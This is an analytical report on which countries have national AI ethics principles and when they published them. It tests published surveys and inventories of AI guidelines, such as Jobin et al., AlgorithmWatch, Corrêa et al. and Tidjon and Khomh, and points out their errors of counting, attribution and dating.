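# National AI ethics principles by country and continent: what exists, when it was published and how coverage compares

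## What counts as a national set of AI ethics principles?

An AI ethics principle is a short statement of how people ought to build or use artificial intelligence, such as that a system should not discriminate or that somebody should answer for its mistakes. Since the late 2010s, many governments, companies, universities, professional associations and international organisations have published lists of such principles. The lists look similar, but they differ in who issued them, whom they cover and whether anyone can enforce them. An accurate count of countries with their own principles depends on getting these details right.

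The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) defines AI ethics as the values, principles and techniques that guide moral conduct in developing and using AI. A principle is more specific than a value such as human dignity and less specific than a technique such as a statistical test for bias.

Australia's list is typical. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples summarises its eight principles as wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Contestability means that people have a process for challenging an outcome, such as a bank's AI system turning down their loan application. The principle leaves open who hears the challenge, how quickly, and what power they have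 to reverse the decision. Regulators or later laws would have to settle those questions.

### Strategies, laws, company codes and declarations

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing and using AI. It may contain ethical principles, but these can be hard to tell from the plans around them. South Africa's 2024 policy framework, for example, puts talent development, digital infrastructure, transparency and the mitigation of bias in a single list of "strategic pillars". Only the norms on that list, such as mitigating bias, are ethical principles, while items such as better infrastructure are goals.

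Most sets of AI principles are soft law, meaning official rules or recommendations that, unlike binding laws, courts and regulators cannot enforce. A law and a set of principles may use identical wording. For example, Canada's government attached six principles, including human oversight and transparency, to its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

Lists of AI principles often mix official texts with company codes, which cover the company that wrote them. A 22-entry list by the Australian consultant Roger Clarke includes Google's principles of June 2018, a Japanese ministry's of October 2017, a House of Lords text of April 2018 and, as its first entry, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Of these four, only the Japanese text came from a national government; the Lords text came from a parliamentary committee.

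International declarations are issued by several governments together, usually through an organisation. Anand and Deng (2023) found eleven such sets in *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and more have followed. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO, 2025) wrote its principles as "a shared foundation" for member states with differing national contexts. A few international texts are binding. One is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly describes it as the first in its field.

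### A five-part test

A text is a national principle set if it meets all of these conditions:

1. A national government issued it or formally adopted it.
2. It applies to the country as a whole.
3. It is about AI.
4. It states named principles as norms.
5. The final text is public.

The first condition requires adoption because governments often leave the drafting to a committee of experts, whose list qualifies only once the government makes it official. The second excludes texts for one city, one industry or one branch of the state. The third excludes general codes for data or digital services, such as the Data Ethics Framework that British officials use alongside their AI guidance. The fourth excludes goals and spending plans, and the fifth excludes drafts for consultation, which a government may rewrite or drop. Principles can qualify whether or not they are legally binding.

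Two counts are necessary because some governments publish their principles as a free-standing document, while others set them out inside a national strategy, policy or law. The strict count includes only the first group, and the broad count includes both groups. The strict count is easier to check, but it leaves out governments that put identical principles in a strategy. The broad count is fairer to those governments, but it requires someone to judge whether a passage in a long plan really lays down norms.

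The choice of definition can change the count substantially. Anand and Deng looked at 193 states and found that 26 had adopted AI principles. For eight of the 26, including Denmark, Norway and Türkiye, the only source in their annex is a document with "strategy" in its title. The annex lists only defence documents for the United States and the United Kingdom, and only a text from Dubai for the United Arab Emirates. Excluding these eleven leaves at most 15 countries for a strict count, and their documents would still need to be checked. Some of the eleven may have other texts that qualify. Anand and Deng were looking for principles that could apply to defence, so a broader definition made sense for their purpose, but their 26 is not a count of countries with free-standing national sets.

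### Borderline cases

The British guidance of June 2019 comes close to qualifying but fails the second condition. The Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service produced it with the Alan Turing Institute. The text is public, and they use it to advise project teams to adopt a framework of ethical values and a set of "actionable principles". However, the guidance belongs to a collection on using AI in the public sector and is intended for readers such as delivery managers and departmental leads, so it does not cover, for example, a private bank building a credit model. The United Kingdom may still have a national set, because the government published five other principles in a policy paper on AI regulation in March 2023, which has to be assessed separately.

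The Université de Montréal led the work on the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence and published its ten principles in 2018. The declaration is Canadian, but a university issued it, and signatures from individuals and organisations do not amount to adoption by a national government.

Both counts exclude principles written for armed forces. Anand and Deng found only two states, the United States and the United Kingdom, with principle sets specifically for defence. France, Australia and Canada had chosen other instruments, such as road maps and frameworks for assessing ethical risk. The British set, in the UK government's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, has five principles and applies primarily to government rather than the private sector. A country could therefore have detailed rules for military AI but no principles for its hospitals or employers.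 A set that excludes military uses can still count. Russia's AI code of ethics excludes them, and its status depends instead on who issued it.

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence are the most recent case and the one most likely to be mistaken for a national set. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published them on 4 December 2026. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential talks over the autumn produced the text. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society.

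There are ten principles, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the full headings. In short:

- Human progress depends on AI as one of its engines.
- Caution with the most advanced AI is common sense.
- AI must serve people and the environment.
- Power brings responsibility and should not escape accountability.
- Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are ultimate.
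- The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- Society should share the benefits and burdens fairly.
- AI should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
- AI should extend the benefits of education, especially to the young and the disadvantaged.

Each heading comes with practical implications. Under accountability, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about, for example, their health or education.

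Ditchley, not the British government, published the Dumfries House Principles, as D'Cruz (2026) confirms on behalf of the King's own foundation in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*. Ditchley also states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles therefore fail the first condition, even though the King is the British head of state and Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the launch at Buckingham Palace, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They also fail the second condition, because they concern the development of AI in general and not its use in the United Kingdom. They only partly meet the fourth, since the first heading is a claim about the value of AI and the sixth concerns scope. It is also unclear how firmly the companies support the text, because Thesis9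 writes of "signatories" while Ditchley mentions only people who contributed in its announcement. If the British government formally adopted the principles for the whole country, they would become a candidate for the strict count.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

Almost any discussion of national principles mentions two international texts. The older is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the OECD AI Principles. The OECD is an organisation of 38 countries, most of them wealthy, and its ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The Recommendation also makes five recommendations to governments,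 on matters including research funding and preparing workers for change. It is not legally binding, but the OECD calls it a political commitment and expects adherents (its members and any other countries that have endorsed it) to do their best to carry it out.

The number of adherents to the OECD principles is slightly uncertain. It began at 42, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), and the OECD's overview of the principles now gives 47. But an undated Riyadh Daily report, *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*, counts Saudi Arabia among ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would make 48 with the organisation's 38 members. The overview is probably out of date, since its figure goes back to May 2024. The 46 members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which has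 worked jointly with the OECD since 2024, are a different group.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation, which is also soft law, has ten principles, including proportionality, fairness, human oversight, and awareness and literacy. UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, adopted it for the whole membership, whereas countries join the OECD text individually. UNESCO had 193 member states at the time, and 194 after the United States rejoined in 2023.

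Endorsing either text does not give a country its own set of principles. The OECD recommends that adherents put the principles into practice in their national policies, but some have not written a national document. In early 2024, according to an OECD assessment in a document from the Austrian Federal Chancellery, 41 adherents had a national AI strategy and three were developing one, which left a few with neither. Adherents that have acted have done so in different ways, including ethics frameworks and AI-specific regulation, according to the OECD. Counting endorsement as enough would also make regional comparisons less useful, because nearly every country would have principles under the UNESCO text and the regions would show almost no difference.

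A government can, however, adopt an international list as its own. Brazil's national AI strategy contains principles that closely match the OECD's, so Brazil is a candidate for the broad count. The relevant date is when Brazil published the strategy, not when it endorsed the OECD text.

### Why each text needs several dates

A single document can have several dates, as the OECD Recommendation does. The responsible committee approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted the text that May. On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council replaced the definition of an AI system. On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the principles, adding passages on misinformation and on the ability to override or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

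The adoption date shows when a government committed itself to its principles, so it is the date to use for deciding which country came first. Using draft dates would place a country that consulted on a draft in 2019 and adopted it in 2021 ahead of one that adopted its principles in 2020. The date of the latest revision matters for comparing content. The OECD principles did not yet mention misinformation in 2020, so a reader who compared a national set from that year with the current OECD wording might wrongly conclude that its drafters had overlooked the subject.

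Official web pages can also give misleading dates and names. The page for the British guidance of June 2019 lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first among its publishers, although that department was created in 2023. The Victorian Law Reform Commission cites Australia's principles from a web page dated 5 October 2022, but the Australian government first published them in 2019.

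## How do surveys find the documents they count?

When researchers began counting AI ethics guidelines in 2019, nobody kept an official register of them. Academic databases do not index most of these texts because they are grey literature, meaning reports and policy papers that governments, companies and charities publish themselves. A survey team has to start from a search engine or an existing list and decide which documents to keep. Those decisions can greatly change the geographic results.

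Most surveys also count documents and not countries. A country with twenty company codes can head the ranking without having a national principle set.

### The search by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena

Several later surveys build on the work of Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) at ETH Zurich, who in *Artificial Intelligence* collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. They started with four "link hubs", web pages that listed links about AI ethics or policy. Paula Boddington, who has written a book on codes of ethics for AI, kept one, the roboticist Alan Winfield kept another, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had the other two. The four pages led to 68 sources, of which 27 were eligible and not duplicates.

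The team then ran six Google searches, using phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical artificial intelligence". They logged out of their accounts and cleared their cookies to make the results less personalised. They found 13 new documents by following every link in the first 30 results of each search, and another 15 in results 31 to 200. The reference lists of the documents already found led to 17 more. The team monitored new publications until 23 April 2019 and added 12 more documents.

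To qualify, a document had to concern AI or a related topic, such as algorithms or machine learning, and to express a moral preference for a course of action. The team left out legislation, official standards, books and academic articles. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, the languages they could read.

In the preprint, the United States has 20 documents and the United Kingdom 14, together more than a third of the total. Japan has four, and Germany, France and Finland have three each. Only 17 countries have any. Africa and South America have none of their own, and neither does China. The preprint's total of 19 for the European Union leaves out the United Kingdom, which was still a member in April 2019, and includes a charter from the Council of Europe, which is a separate organisation.

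Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that language may have skewed their results towards English. Their table allows a rough check because it records how they found each document. Only two of the 84 have titles in another language: a French report on the ethics of robotics research and an Italian government paper on AI in public services. The team found the French report through a reference list and the Italian one through a link hub, not through their Google searches. All six search phrases were in English, so the team's ability to read Greek or German probably made little difference to what those searches found.

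### How many of the 84 are national principle sets?

The strict count uses a five-part test that begins with the issuer. Jobin and colleagues classify only 18 of their 84 documents as governmental, so the other 66 do not qualify. Those 66 include 19 from companies and nine from academic and research institutions, among them the Montréal Declaration. They also include the *Principles of Robotics* from a British research council, a public body that funds science but does not make national policy.

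The 18 governmental documents all fail on another condition or turn out not to express a government's own position.

| Country | Document | Found through | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, October 2016 | Link hub | Policy report with recommendations |
| United States | National AI research and development plan, October 2016 | Link hub | Research plan |
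| Japan | *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society*, March 2017 | Google | Report by an advisory board |
| Germany | Report on automated and connected driving, June 2017 | Link hub | Covers one sector |
| South Korea | Master plan for the "intelligent information society", July 2017 | Link hub | Government plan listing tasks |
| Japan | Draft AI research and development guidelines, July 2017 | Link hub | Draft |
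| United Kingdom | Information Commissioner's paper on big data and AI, September 2017 | Google | Regulator's advice on data protection |
| France | Data protection authority's report on algorithms, December 2017 | Link hub | Regulator's report |
| Norway | *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, January 2018 | Google | Regulator's advice on privacy |
| France | Villani report, March 2018 | Link hub | Report addressed to the government |
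| Italy | Paper on AI "at the service of the citizen", March 2018 | Link hub | Covers public services |
| United Kingdom | House of Lords report, April 2018 | Link hub | From a parliamentary committee |
| Singapore | Discussion paper on AI and personal data, June 2018 | Link hub | Discussion paper |
| India | Discussion paper on a national AI strategy, June 2018 | Link hub | Discussion paper |
| United Kingdom | Initial code for health and care technology, September 2018 | Google | Covers one sector |
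| Finland | *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, September 2018 | Link hub | Ministry report on working life |
| Australia | *Australia's Ethics Framework*, April 2019 | Later monitoring | Discussion paper |
| United Arab Emirates | Smart Dubai's AI principles, probably 2018 | Later monitoring | Covers one emirate |

These judgements rest on each document's title, issuer and audience, and on which part of it the Zurich team analysed. The South Korean plan is the most debatable case, because it was a final text for the whole country and a close reading might find norms among its tasks that would bring it into the broad count. With or without it, the broad count would be at or near zero for a list that is often treated as a global overview of AI principles.

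Timing explains part of this. Four of the 18 were drafts or discussion papers, and Australia, for example, published its final principles later in 2019. But the list includes the Japanese draft of 2017 and omits the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Japanese government adopted in March 2019, some weeks before the search ended.

Another weakness is that a government's appearance in the survey depended largely on whether one of the four English-language link hubs had already listed its text. The "found through" column shows that 12 of the 18 governmental documents came from these hubs, four from Google and two from the later monitoring. Reference lists produced 17 documents overall but no governmental ones.

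### Two smaller surveys

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) aims to compare the guidelines that mattered most in international debate, so its sample is deliberately small. Hagendorff searched six search engines and databases, including Google and Web of Science, for documents no more than five years old, and kept 21. Hagendorff gives no cut-off date, but the list includes the OECD principles, so it must have closed after 22 May 2019.

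Hagendorff's survey excludes documents that "only refer to a national context", such as the Smart Dubai principles and the House of Lords report. This makes it close to useless for geographic coverage, since the rule removes lists that governments write for their own countries.

Hagendorff made exceptions for three texts because they represented the largest AI "superpowers": the European Commission's expert guidelines, the Obama administration's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and the Beijing AI Principles. The comparison table calls them the "AI principles" of the EU, the US and China, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that the United States and China each had a national set. The American text is the policy report that fails the test above. The Chinese text came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and had the backing of China's science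 ministry, which is weaker than formal adoption.

Hagendorff's sample also changed between versions. The preprint gives 21 guidelines and an age limit of five years, while a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) gives 22 guidelines and a limit of three years. Figures quoted from Hagendorff are therefore ambiguous unless the version is cited.

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 36 documents, in January 2020. According to *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), the Harvard team chose prominent texts about AI in general. They left out purely descriptive documents and those about a single application such as facial recognition, and they kept the number low so that readers could compare the documents side by side in a chart.

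The 36 documents came from Latin America, East and South Asia, the Middle East, North America and Europe, a wider spread than in the Zurich survey, although Africa is again missing. Corrêa and colleagues report that governmental bodies issued 13 of them, but their full breakdown by issuer adds up to only 35. The sample includes the Indian discussion paper of 2018 and a Chinese white paper on technical standardisation, so the governmental total is not a count of national principle sets either.

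### A follow-up built on earlier lists

In February 2020, two of the three Zurich researchers repeated their search in a study for the Council of Europe, this time also accepting documents in Spanish and Dutch. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) covers 116 documents. The researchers first screened four existing collections, including their own 2019 survey and the Harvard one. They then went through the websites of 45 leading AI companies, using a ranking from the American magazine Datamation, and finished with an open web search.

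The authors found that most documents came from Europe, North America and Asia, and that the "global south" was underrepresented, but their method was unlikely to show otherwise. They checked 45 companies one by one but did nothing comparable for governments, such as visiting the website of each country's digital ministry. They also excluded texts aimed only at the public sector and all texts from intergovernmental organisations. The survey therefore covers guidance for companies better than it covers what governments have published.

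### The AlgorithmWatch inventory

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, launched the largest early collection in 2019 and let the public submit entries. Its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) gives two totals, 167 on the page with the list and 173 on the page that describes it. Corrêa and colleagues used the lower total.

*In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) introduced the revised list that April. It noted that most of the guidelines came from the wealthy countries of the OECD and that voices from the "global South" were poorly represented. The list contains one South African entry, from a civil society group, and nothing from Latin America.

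AlgorithmWatch's total overstates the number of distinct guidelines. It lists the Villani report, a policy paper by the Internet Society and another on gender and AI twice each, under different issuers. One entry is a New York Times article. The country labels also don't reliably show who issued a text. A UNESCO study appears under France, presumably because UNESCO has its headquarters in Paris, and the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics appears under Italy. Lithuania's only entry is from the Republic of Užupis, an artists' quarter of Vilnius that declared itself independent. AlgorithmWatch counts DeepMind as American, but the survey by Jobin and colleagues counts it as British.

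AlgorithmWatch's inventory includes 17 of the 18 governmental documents from the Zurich list in the table above, some in a later edition. For the remaining one, a discussion paper from Singapore, it has a newer text from the same regulator. Whether the inventory's contributors copied the Zurich list or drew on the same sources, the overlap does not confirm either collection's coverage as two independent searches would.

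Both also omit the Japanese principles of March 2019. The inventory, last updated in April 2020, lacks China's governance principles of June 2019 and the final Australian principles too, though the two governments had released these by then. For each of the three countries it lists an earlier or less official text: the Japanese draft, the Beijing AI Principles and the Australian discussion paper. A researcher who looked only at the country column would think that all three were covered.

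AlgorithmWatch left out adopted legislation because it sorts documents by whether anyone enforces them, and laws are binding by definition. Jobin and colleagues also excluded legislation, as did Ienca and Vayena. The exclusion matters only for the broad count, since a government that set out its principles in a law would be missing from all three surveys.

AlgorithmWatch had no dedicated funding for the inventory, and its attempts to maintain it with volunteers failed. It stopped accepting submissions in April 2024 and keeps the list online as an archive.

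### How Corrêa's team reused older collections

Corrêa and colleagues, most of them at a university in Porto Alegre, Brazil, wanted a larger and more varied sample than earlier surveys had. They started with 167 entries from AlgorithmWatch and 90 from Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, an online collection that Yi Zeng and colleagues in Beijing described in 2018. After removing duplicates, they looked for more documents with search engines and web-scraping software, using English phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Framework" and "Data Ethics". Their final sample had 200 documents from 37 countries.

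The two collections had 257 entries between them, so at least 57 must have been dropped as duplicates or for other reasons to reach the final 200, and more if the new searches added any. Corrêa and colleagues do not say how many of the 200 came from each source, so readers cannot tell from the paper how far the new searches filled gaps in the older lists.

The survey of 200 documents defined guidelines broadly, including legal frameworks, codes of conduct, practical guides and software tools as well as principles, and it covered robotics and data science. Ten researchers each coded a share of the documents, and one team member then reviewed all 200 to apply the same standard throughout. Governments issued 24% of them, or about 48. The paper gives no exact cut-off date, but 64.5% of the documents date from 2017 to 2019. The survey's 2024 version therefore mostly describes the situation five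 or more years earlier.

Corrêa and colleagues are inconsistent about how many languages their survey covered. They say they limited the search to four languages but name five (English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish), and elsewhere they describe the sample as being in six. All the languages they name are European. The two Zurich-based surveys also relied only on European languages, so none of the three could include a text that existed only in Chinese, Arabic or Korean.

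### Where did the rest of the 200 documents go?

The regional percentages in Corrêa's survey do not add up to 100. North America has 34.5% of the documents (58 from the United States and 11 from Canada), Europe appears to have 31.5% and Asia has 11.5%. South America, Africa and Oceania together have less than 4.5%. The total is at most 82%, so at least 36 documents are unaccounted for.

Footnotes explain most of the difference. The 31.5% covers only Western Europe and the 11.5% only East Asia, so India's single document is not counted in the Asian figure. Another 13 documents came from intergovernmental organisations and belong to no country. Subtracting those leaves about 23 documents, also 11.5% of the sample, which presumably come from the rest of Europe and the rest of Asia.

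The breakdown by country is also incomplete. Thirteen countries account for 77% of the documents, 24 others for 12.5%, the European Union for 4.5% and the United Nations for 3%, which adds up to only 97%. The EU and the UN together have 15 documents, more than the 13 that the authors attribute to all intergovernmental organisations, so they must have classified some texts inconsistently.

The figures "Europe 31.5%, Asia 11.5%" therefore understate both continents' shares. They also count documents from every kind of issuer, including companies. In North America, private companies produced 24 of the 69 documents and governments only 12. To interpret any total by continent, such as those that Tidjon and Khomh published in 2022, readers need to know what the regions include and who issued the documents.

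### Do the gaps pass from one survey to the next?

Surveys find some of their documents in earlier surveys and collections. Ienca and Vayena drew on the Zurich and Harvard surveys, and Corrêa and colleagues drew on AlgorithmWatch, whose government entries nearly match the Zurich list. A text that the first compilers missed can enter a later survey only if the new team finds it elsewhere. Corrêa's team would have had to find Japan's principles of March 2019 in the Beijing collection or through their own search, because AlgorithmWatch could not have supplied them.

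Mistakes can spread in the same way. Corrêa and colleagues write that the Zurich sample included the OECD Recommendation, but the Recommendation is not in the preprint's list, and OECD ministers adopted it a month after that search ended.

But a new team that works in different languages can find some of the documents that earlier surveys missed. Latin America had no documents in the Zurich survey or the AlgorithmWatch inventory, but it has seven in Corrêa's survey, three of them from Brazil. China had none in the Zurich survey and two in the inventory, and it has 11 in Corrêa's. Corrêa's team in Porto Alegre could search in Portuguese and Spanish, and the Beijing collection probably helped them find the Chinese documents.

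Some of the increase must be due to time. Ceweb.br's *Mapping principles of artificial intelligence*, an undated Brazilian study, compared documents from the United States, Europe and Asia because it found none produced for Brazil. A Brazilian study is unlikely to have missed a prominent text in Portuguese. An early count of zero for Brazil may therefore have been correct, so it is not safe to attribute every zero to language bias.

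Corrêa and colleagues call their results a "true snapshot" of the global landscape, but they also deny that countries missing from it are ignoring AI ethics. They argue that language barriers and other factors left them unaware of some discussions, and they point to published work on AI ethics in Africa in forms they had not searched for. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the claim that the survey missed some discussions is better supported, given how the team assembled the sample.

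### OECD.AI and the databases still in use

In *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape*, Saheb (2024) avoided company codes by using only government policy documents, all 57 of them from OECD.AI, the OECD's online observatory of national AI policies. Saheb says the documents come from 24 countries and two regions, the European Union and the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). One of the 24 is Dubai, which is not a country, so the true number is 23. None of these countries is in Africa or South America.

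The survey has no exact cut-off date. Saheb submitted the article in June 2022 and describes the documents as those available "at the time of writing". In August 2022 OECD.AI listed an ethical framework for AI from Colombia that is not in the survey, so Saheb either collected the sample before that entry appeared or left it out.

The 57 documents are also not all sets of principles. Saheb used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and identified 19 topics. They include transparency and fairness, but also the testing of self-driving cars, children's safety online and targeted advertising, so many of the documents must be policies for a single sector or problem. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to a survey of national governments, but each document would still have to pass the five-part test.

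OECD.AI depends on governments to report their own initiatives, so it is authoritative on what they report but can miss other initiatives. For example, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact with provisions on AI, but in August 2022 only Chile had listed its participation. The database also covers much more than AI principles, and has included Australia's general code for the conduct of research and a South African study of the ethics of genetics.

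For a count in December 2026, the AlgorithmWatch inventory is useful only as a historical record. Corrêa and colleagues have published their data openly and describe the work as an ongoing project, but it is unclear whether anyone has kept the 200 documents up to date or whether the Linking AI Principles collection is still growing. OECD.AI is the best of these sources for new texts because the OECD runs it as a standing service and governments supply the entries, although an entry may be years behind the policy it describes.

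It is more reliable to start with a list of countries and look for each one's text. Anand and Deng did this for 193 states, and the Global Index on Responsible AI uses researchers in the countries it covers. This takes longer, but unlike a collection of documents, it includes the countries where nobody found anything, so others can check those results.

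## Does the 2022 count by country and continent hold up?

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, compare countries and continents directly instead of counting documents. They rank 29 countries by how many principles each has released, give a total for each of six continents, and say which country came first on several of them. Both worked at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, and were mainly interested in the gap between ethical principles and practice. Their ranking has serious problems, some of which can be found by adding up the numbers.

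### How the study worked

Tidjon and Khomh inspected more than 350 reports and websites from companies, governments and international organisations. They kept 100, using three criteria: reliability (official recognition of the institution behind the text), recency (publication between 2016 and 2022) and diversity (a collection that included texts from every inhabited continent). They also read each candidate to see whether it clearly referred to ethical principles, with a phrase such as "our principles", or to ways of implementing them.

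For each set of principles, they recorded the issuer, title, location, date, type of institution and continent, along with the number of principles and their names. They then searched the names in Microsoft Excel using patterns that each match several forms of a word, such as "transparent" and "transparency". They found 521 keyword occurrences, each being one appearance of a principle's name in a surveyed document, and grouped them under 33 keywords ranging from fairness and privacy to solidarity and controllability.

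The 2022 count gives totals by country in one table and by continent in another. The table here combines the two and adds up the country totals for each continent.

| Continent | Total for each country or territory | Sum of these | Continent total in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | United Kingdom 53, Germany 28, France 14, Belgium 12, Finland 10, Russia 10, Switzerland 10, Ireland 9, Sweden 9, Norway 7, Amsterdam 5, Spain 5, Italy 4, Netherlands 3 | 179 | 210 |
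| North America | United States 167, Canada 29 | 196 | 201 |
| Asia | China 27, Japan 25, South Korea 19, Singapore 14, Israel 6, India 5, United Arab Emirates 4, Hong Kong 3 | 103 | 103 |
| Oceania | Australia 12, New Zealand 11 | 23 | 23 |
| South America | Colombia 10, Chile 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Africa | South Africa 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 29 entries | 521 | 557 |

### The two tables disagree

The continent totals add up to 557, which is 36 more than the 521 occurrences that Tidjon and Khomh say they extracted. Europe's total is 31 higher than the sum of its countries and North America's is five higher, while the other four continents match. Europe leads North America by 210 to 201 in the continent table, but North America leads by 196 to 179 when the country counts are added up.

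Europe's surplus might come from European Union texts, which belong to the continent but to no single country. Tidjon and Khomh use "EU" as a location elsewhere in the study, but they don't mention the discrepancy, and EU texts would not explain the extra five in North America. Until someone reconciles the tables, we can't tell from the study which of the top two continents ranks first.

The list of countries wrongly includes Amsterdam as well as the Netherlands, so it covers at most 28 countries. It also lists Hong Kong, a Chinese territory, separately from mainland China. Adding Hong Kong's count of three to the mainland's 27 would give China 30 and put it in third place, ahead of Canada and Germany.

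### What do the 521 occurrences measure?

The totals are probably not counts of keyword occurrences, because some countries' totals are smaller than the number of different keywords found in their documents. Tidjon and Khomh report finding seven keywords for the United Arab Emirates (transparency, accountability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and explainability), but its total is four. Israel has eight keywords and a total of six, and Chile has five keywords and a total of four.

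The study's country table seems to add up the number of principles each document lists. The seven sample records in the study include one document each from India, Chile and South Africa, with five, four and six principles, and these numbers match the three countries' totals. This would also explain the overall total of 521, which is about five principles for each of the 100 sets, a normal length for such a list.

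Neither the number of headings nor the number of keywords is a good measure of how much a country has done, because both depend on how the drafters arranged their text. The 2019 wording of the OECD AI Principles, for example, has five headings, one of which is "robustness, security and safety". It scores five by heading but 11 by keyword, because the headings contain 11 of the study's 33 keywords. A government that copied the list and gave each idea its own heading would more than double its score by heading without adding any commitments.

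Counting documents avoids this problem but gives higher totals to countries where many organisations write principles. The United States has 32% of the total in this study, compared with 24% of the documents in the 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues and 29% in the later survey by Corrêa and colleagues. The choice of unit and sample matters more for the comparison with the United Kingdom. The American total is 3.2 times the British total in this study, but only 1.4 times in the survey by Jobin and colleagues.

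Asia has more countries in the table than North America, eight to two, although North America's total is nearly twice as large. Geographic coverage is the share of a region's countries that have a national principle set, so each country should be counted once, however many principles it lists, and the count should be divided by the number of countries in the region.

### Whose principles are they?

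Tidjon and Khomh describe countries as "releasing" national principles, but their collection also includes texts from companies, universities and associations. Of the seven sample records, only those for India and Chile clearly come from a national government. The British record is from a research institute, and the American one is from the IEEE, an engineers' association with members worldwide. The New Zealand record is labelled "government", but the AI Forum, a membership association, issued the text.

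The Canadian record is the university-led Montréal Declaration. If the country table adds up principles the way it seems to, ten of Canada's 29 principles come from the declaration. Without them, Canada would fall from third place to a tie with South Korea for sixth.

This mixing also makes the content of the principles hard to interpret. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, found meaningful differences between texts from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. A country's profile in a mixed collection may therefore reflect which kinds of organisation are active there. According to an abstract on The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, private companies from the "US-West axis" dominate the discussion. The large American total is therefore weak evidence about the American government.

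South Africa is the clearest case of a wrong attribution. Tidjon and Khomh call it the first African country with national principles, "via" Research ICT Africa, a research institute. The 2019 document makes recommendations on including sub-Saharan Africa in the global debate on AI ethics, and one of its six points is to define African values for AI. The South African government did not issue it, and it was not written for South Africa in particular.

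In GISWatch's *AI in Africa* (2019), a contributor from the institute's own academic network described "very sparse collective attempts" by African governments to deal with the issues AI raised. The South African government launched its National AI Policy Framework only in 2024, and the International Institute of Communications, in *Responsible AI is a Strategic Imperative for Africa*, calls this the country's "initial move" towards a national AI policy. Africa's total of six in the 2022 study should therefore be zero if only government texts count.

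Some of the study's findings that a country had no principles are also unreliable. Tidjon and Khomh state that Brazil had no national principles, although its 2021 AI strategy contains some. Yet they counted principles from the same kind of document for Chile, whose national AI policy they cite from a law firm's English summary. They also omit Denmark and Türkiye, although both had published the strategies that put them among Anand and Deng's 26 states. That total is close to the study's 29, but the two lists contain different countries and use different definitions, so the totals do not confirm each other.

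The study's table of practical guidelines gives "US" as the location of a well-known British text, the guidance of June 2019 that the Alan Turing Institute in London helped to produce. That table is separate from the count of principles, but the mistake is a reason to check the locations in the main data before relying on them.

### Who came first?

Tidjon and Khomh write that the United Kingdom was the first country in Europe to publish national principles, followed by Germany, France and Belgium. In South America, they put Colombia first and Chile second. Both sequences are identical to the countries' ranking by number of principles. Tidjon and Khomh give no publication dates to support either sequence, so they may have ranked the countries by number of principles and then described the result as an order of publication.

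Their wording for the other continents strengthens this suspicion. They call China "the first country with the highest number of principles" in Asia, and use the same phrase for Australia in Oceania. Here "first" must mean ranked first. Reading it as "earliest" would be wrong for Asia, since Japan's government adopted its principles in March 2019 and China's followed that June.

The dates also show that the British claim is wrong. The British government first proposed AI principles for all sectors in a July 2022 policy paper, two months after Tidjon and Khomh posted their data. It revised them in the March 2023 paper. The study is not a reliable source for the order in which principles were published on any continent.

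### Why the margin of error means little

Tidjon and Khomh attach a margin of error of 8.25% to their 100 sets of principles, at a confidence level of 90%. This makes the sample sound like an opinion poll. The figure matches the standard formula for a proportion in a random sample:

margin of error = z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

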